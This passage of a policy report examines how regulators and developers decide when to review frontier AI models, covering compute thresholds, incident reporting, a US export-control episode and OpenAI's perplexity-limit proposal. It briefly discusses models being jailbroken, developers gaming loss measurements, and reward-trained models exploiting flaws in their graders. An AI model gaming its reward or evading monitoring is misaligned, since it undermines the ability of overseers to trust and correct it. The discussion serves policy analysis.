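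OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical in cybersecurity in September 2026. If the lag stays between four and seven months, an open-weight model with similar hacking skills will appear between January and April 2027. That leaves time to fix many known flaws in widely used software, but probably not to replace old systems in hospitals or power stations. An overseer who started the six-month cycle from the earlier example only when GPT-6 Astra appeared might not finish before the open-weight model arrived, and one who waited for the open-weight model would have no time left.

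The window may be longer for small groups of attackers, because the largest open-weight models are hard to run. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1.4 terabytes of memory even at four bits each, far more than an ordinary computer has. But attackers can rent the necessary machines, so a model's size raises the cost of an attack without preventing it.

### What frequent testing costs

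METR's assessment of Anthropic needed about two and a half full-time people, so repeating it every quarter at four companies would need about ten. The cost of employing them is a smaller obstacle than finding people with the right skills, who are scarce. Companies also may not want outsiders looking at their most sensitive data four times a year.

The time an assessment takes is a harder problem. If the assessment in the example took eleven weeks, as METR's did, rather than a month, the margin would grow by about 2 points, or by almost 4 if scores rose twice as fast. Developers are also under pressure to release models quickly. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given some staff and outside testers only days to assess new models, compared with up to six months for GPT-4.

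A short test can be worth using even if it is less accurate. At the current pace of 14 points a year, one extra point of measurement error is equivalent to 26 days of delay. At double that pace, it is equivalent to only 13 days. The faster models improve, the more sense it makes to accept a rougher result that arrives sooner. For example, monthly quick tests with an error of 5 points instead of 3 would reduce the margin from 17 points to about 14 at double the current pace, but only from 10 to 9.7 at the current pace.

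A rushed test may miss a danger altogether, but this calculation treats it as only slightly less precise. One tester told the *Financial Times* that some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities became apparent only two months into testing. Quick tests are therefore better for deciding when to begin a full assessment than for replacing one. SecureBio's 18-day test of GPT-6.2 Astra shows that a few weeks can be enough to find a serious fault, but the test covered only particular biological dangers.

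Slower progress would also give assessors more time. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged AI developers to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). If progress slowed from 28 ECI points a year back to 14, the margin would fall from 17 points to 10, the same reduction as cutting the whole six-month cycle to three months.

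## What sets off an official review, and does it come in time?

A company can change its own testing schedule within weeks, but changing a law often takes years, so it matters which event a law uses to trigger a review. Rules for AI models use five kinds of trigger: the amount of computation used in training, an upcoming release, a calendar date, a reported incident and a measured ability. AI progress makes some of these outdated much sooner than others.

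| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Training with more than 10²⁵ operations, or a decision by the European Commission | Notify the Commission within two weeks | The Commission can change the threshold |
| EU code of practice (voluntary) | Release of a model that meets the Act's test | Report on the model by release | Usually every six months for a developer's best models |
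| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | Release of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Public report by release | Yearly review of the safety plan |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Safety incident at a large developer | Report within 72 hours | Yearly review of the safety plan |
| US Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | Result on a classified cybersecurity benchmark | Voluntary access for up to 30 days | Agencies must maintain the benchmark |

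On paper, none of these rules makes a developer wait for official permission to release a model.

### Counting computations

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", a risk of large-scale harm, once its training has used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing that total or learning that it will. It must also test the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026.

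Within two years of GPT-4's release, DeepSeek had built a much more capable model, the reasoning model R1, that the EU's presumption doesn't cover. A common estimate of training computation is 6 × parameters × tokens, counting only the parameters that a model uses for each token. DeepSeek made R1 from V3, which uses 37 billion parameters per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for V3, a third of the EU threshold, and turning it into R1 added little. GPT-4 is above the threshold, at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations by common estimates, but R1 scores about 14 points higher on the ECI.

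A fixed threshold can also become too low. As developers spend more on training, models well behind the frontier pass 10²⁵ operations too, and officials have to deal with all of them. The threshold has to rise if it is meant to pick out only the few most advanced models, but it has to fall as training methods improve if it is meant to catch every model with a given dangerous skill.

The Commission can change the threshold without a new law. It can also designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, including benchmark results and the number of users. The amendments to the Act it proposed in November 2025 mainly postpone rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as in hiring, and do not change the threshold. In California, the Department of Technology has to recommend updates to SB 53's definitions every year from 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them.

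Computation has these problems, but it is the only trigger a developer can calculate before training starts, when there is not yet a model to test.

### Releases, dates and incidents

A release trigger keeps up with progress because each new model sets it off. But under both the EU code and SB 53, the developer's report is due only when the model comes out, so an official may start reading it on the day the public gets access. If the report reveals a serious problem, the remedy is to restrict or withdraw a model that people already use, which is impossible if the model is open-weight.

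A release trigger also misses models that a company uses only internally. SB 53 partly fills this gap by requiring developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule.

Reviews on a fixed schedule fall behind by a predictable amount, about 7 ECI points between six-monthly updates and 14 between yearly ones. The EU code lets a developer skip an update if it will release a more capable model within a month, which makes sense because the new model needs its own report. Reviewing the safety plan only once a year is a bigger problem, because the plan sets out which safeguards each ability requires.

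Incident reports go out of date more slowly than other triggers for review, because a death or a stolen model is serious whatever the state of the technology. The deadlines are also short. The EU code gives developers 2 days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious security breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

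This trigger's weakness is that something must first go wrong and someone must notice. California's deadline runs from when the developer discovers the incident. A 72-hour deadline wouldn't have shortened the eleven months Anthropic took to find the gap in its classifiers.

The version of New York's law that legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred a large developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law in December on condition that legislators amend it, and the amendments dropped the ban and brought the law much closer to California's. New York is also setting up an office to oversee developers, which could help the state act on the reports it receives.

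### A benchmark that outsiders can't see

In the US, a model's measured ability triggers federal review. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 and published in the Federal Register, gave agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of models' cybersecurity skills and to decide how capable a "covered frontier model" has to be. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify. Their developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the models to other "trusted partners", which the government helps to choose. Public release may come even later.

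An unsigned draft allowed 90 days for review, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) suggests that a longer review might have seemed too burdensome for such a fast-moving industry. At the current pace, though, even a 90-day review would finish before its results were badly out of date. The 30-day limit also rules out some kinds of review, such as METR's assessment of Anthropic, which took eleven weeks and would have fit within 90 days.

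Measured ability is closer than computing power to what overseers care about, but the tests can saturate. The law firm Cooley, in *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026), notes that agencies have to maintain the benchmark as well as develop it, presumably because the best models keep improving. If agencies keep the required level fixed, more and more models will qualify for designation. If they raise it each time the best models improve, an open-weight model that catches up six months later may escape designation, even though it has the same skills that once counted as dangerous.

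Outsiders may never learn which choice the agencies make. The benchmarks are classified, and another law firm, Paul, Weiss, warns that the government may never publish them. Secrecy also prevents the kind of outside audit that found wrong answers in MMLU. Cooley contrasts this secrecy with the EU's public criteria.

The order also covers only cybersecurity, so a model that could help someone build a biological weapon but was poor at hacking wouldn't qualify. It doesn't call for a new test when a released model gets better tools or further training. The Atlantic Council, a think tank, argues in *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* that Congress should have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation lead evaluation, because the order relies on intelligence and cyber-defence agencies and gives the government's established model testers only a supporting role.

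### Nineteen days without two models

On 12 June 2026, ten days after Trump signed the order, the government used a different power when the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos. Anthropic had released Fable three days earlier. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, wrote at the time that the controls barred foreigners from using Fable. Anthropic withdrew both models, and they became available again on 1 July.

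The trigger seems to have been a warning rather than a test. Companies including Amazon had said that users could "jailbreak" the models, or get around their safeguards, according to a summary on thenote.app. The classified benchmark wasn't due for another 50 days, so the government had no official threshold to compare the models with. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, called the export letter "standardless" and said the technical facts behind it were contested.

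Nineteen days is long enough for testers to reproduce a known jailbreak, which takes hours, and check whether a repair blocks it. It is also long enough to look directly for dangerous skills, since GPT-6 Astra later needed only 41 hours to develop a working attack on a browser.

Showing in 19 days that no other jailbreak works is much harder. If testers make 300 independent attempts and all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, an attacker who makes 500 attempts is 99% likely to succeed at least once. Real attackers also learn from their failures, so the test result is even less reassuring. A controlled trial with novices would have taken longer than the withdrawal lasted. The review could therefore have shown that Anthropic had fixed a particular fault, but not that the models were safe in general. Without published test results, outsiders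 can't tell whether the review showed that the fault was fixed.

The legal basis was doubtful too. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, someone who uses Fable online never sees its parameters or code, so it is hard to treat that use as a "release" of technology under the export rules. If it wasn't a release, the department had no authority to restrict foreigners inside the United States. The government will probably reply, according to the essay, that users could train a rival model on Fable's answers, which would make access almost equivalent to a release.

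OpenAI's next model family had a similar delay. On 26 June, at the government's request, the company released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared a wider launch. OpenAI said this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default, according to the risk consultancy RANE (2026). Fortune (2026) described the arrangement as essentially a licensing regime, although the June order explicitly states that it doesn't authorise one. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, considers the arrangement worse than formal licensing in some ways, because companies can't predict or effectively dispute the government's decisions.

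There is a case for such a power. The Commerce Department acted three days after Fable's release, while a yearly review or a report on a model that nobody had yet misused would have come far too late. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* is highly critical, but it says the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It recommends that Congress allow temporary restrictions, with mandatory disclosure and a right to go to court. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had argued the same month that governments should be able to block a model if outside assessors find unacceptable risks, but he also wanted protection against arbitrary decisions.

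The administration finished its framework for voluntary reviews in early August but didn't publish it. Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unclear in October which models the framework covers. A developer planning a release therefore can't tell from public rules whether a review will begin or what would end it.

### What banks mean by model risk

Banks were managing "model risk" long before language models existed. To a bank, a model is a quantitative method that turns data into estimates, such as the chance that a borrower won't repay a loan. Model risk is the harm that follows if the estimates are wrong or people misuse them. Banks therefore worry mainly that a model will perform badly, while overseers of frontier AI also worry that a model will be capable enough to be dangerous.

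The best-known US guidance is SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued in 2011. It called for qualified people, independent of a model's builders, to check whether the method made sense, monitor the model's use and compare its predictions with what happened. Banks were to review each model at least once a year to see whether it still worked as intended and whether the last validation was still enough. They were also to validate material changes to a model.

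Suppose a model predicts that 2% of 1,000 borrowers will default, and 35 do instead of 20. The standard error is about 4.4 defaults, so the gap is unlikely to be chance, and the bank should investigate without waiting for the yearly review. This check works because the bank soon sees how many borrowers default. Nobody can validate an estimate of catastrophic AI risk this way, because the event may never have happened and the estimate is meant to help prevent it.

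In April 2026 the banking agencies replaced SR 11-7 with guidance that ties the depth and timing of checks more closely to each model's risk. The new guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly. Banks still have a general duty to manage the risks of any tool they use, but they have the least specific guidance for the tools that change fastest.

Even the old yearly review would have been too infrequent for these tools, because a bank that always used Anthropic's latest model could have switched models several times between reviews. SR 11-7's other trigger for review, a material change, would work better, as long as the supplier tells the bank when the model changes.

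### A limit on how well models predict text

In late 2026 OpenAI's leaders proposed a trigger that would apply before a model is finished. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts text it hasn't seen, and a lower score means better predictions.

Suppose a model predicts four tokens of computer code one at a time, giving the correct tokens probabilities of 80%, 50%, 25% and 10%. The product of these probabilities is 0.01, and its fourth root, about 0.32, is the model's typical probability for the correct token. Perplexity is 1 divided by this number, or about 3.2, so the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among roughly three equally likely tokens. Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which here is 1.15.

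Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's own test losses on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). The test text is internal OpenAI code, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). The first three losses below and the range in which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The last column converts each loss into a typical probability, assuming natural logarithms.

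| Model | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| A recent model with groundbreaking results in mathematics | about 0.76 | 47% |
| Expected further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | about 50% |

Pachocki proposed that developers agree not to go below a certain loss until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, backed the idea on 30 November in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

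Loss has several advantages as a trigger. Developers can measure it during training, well before a release, and it doesn't depend on a fixed list of questions that a model may eventually answer correctly. It also reflects improvements in training methods, which a limit on computing power doesn't. A METR employee who writes as Tenobrus made this last point in a comment that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

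But nobody knows which loss corresponds to which danger. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, remarked that no one had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's chart. The loss also differs by only 0.23 between GPT-3.5 and a model that makes mathematical discoveries, so an error of 0.05 in setting a limit could be more than half the distance between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

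### Three objections from Anthropic

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's losses and called the measure an excellent research tool, but objected to using it alone as a limit.

One objection is that loss misses much of what makes a model capable, including the effects of reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's capability index, the AECI. The table gives the figures as oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces them.

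| OpenAI model | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss but score 15.5 points apart, which is more than a year of progress at the recent pace. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models but scores 12 points below o3, so a loss threshold of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing the stronger o3.

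These comparisons rely on Anthropic's own index, but the public record shows the same pattern. Mowshowitz points out that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Yet GPT-5, released between the two, is 24 points above GPT-4 on the public ECI. Overseers who watched only loss would have missed most of the progress from reasoning models, though they would have noticed more in 2026, when OpenAI's losses began to fall quickly again.

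Kaplan also objects that developers could easily manipulate the number. Loss depends on how a program divides text into tokens. If a model gives "rain" a probability of 50% and then gives "bow" a probability of 50%, its loss is 0.69 per token. If "rainbow" is a single token, the same knowledge gives it a probability of 25% and a loss of 1.39. The model would look far weaker without being any less capable. Measuring loss per character would prevent this trick, but a developer could also save useful training data for a stage after the official measurement.

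The same problem makes comparisons difficult. Each company tests its models on its own code, so a loss of 0.8 at OpenAI and a loss of 0.8 at Anthropic aren't equivalent. Even comparisons within OpenAI are uncertain, because GPT-4o divides text differently from GPT-4. Mowshowitz argues that the trend within one company is still useful at first, even if nobody can compare levels across companies.

The last objection is that a limit would keep companies from improving pretraining and so give them a reason to put more computing power into reinforcement learning. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) quotes Kaplan's warning that this "may be a more dangerous path". One reason is that a model trained for rewards can learn to earn them in ways its developers didn't intend, such as exploiting a flaw in the program that grades it. But the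 objection is a prediction about how companies would behave, and a second limit, on reinforcement learning, might prevent the shift.

Pachocki's proposal allows for part of this criticism because it calls for limits "based on perplexity and other measurements", as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Kaplan also wants several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. The two companies therefore disagree more about how much weight to give loss than about whether to use it.

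One way to combine the measures is to start a review when a model passes either a loss limit or a capability limit. o3 would then set off a review because of its capabilities, even though its loss was unremarkable. A very large new model would set one off during pretraining, before anyone could test its capabilities. A developer would have to manipulate both numbers to avoid a review.

Someone outside the company would still have to check the numbers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to place evaluators from several organisations inside the company, with access similar to its own risk assessors'. If other developers did the same, the evaluators could measure every model's loss per character on the same hidden text, which no company can do alone without showing the text to its rivals.
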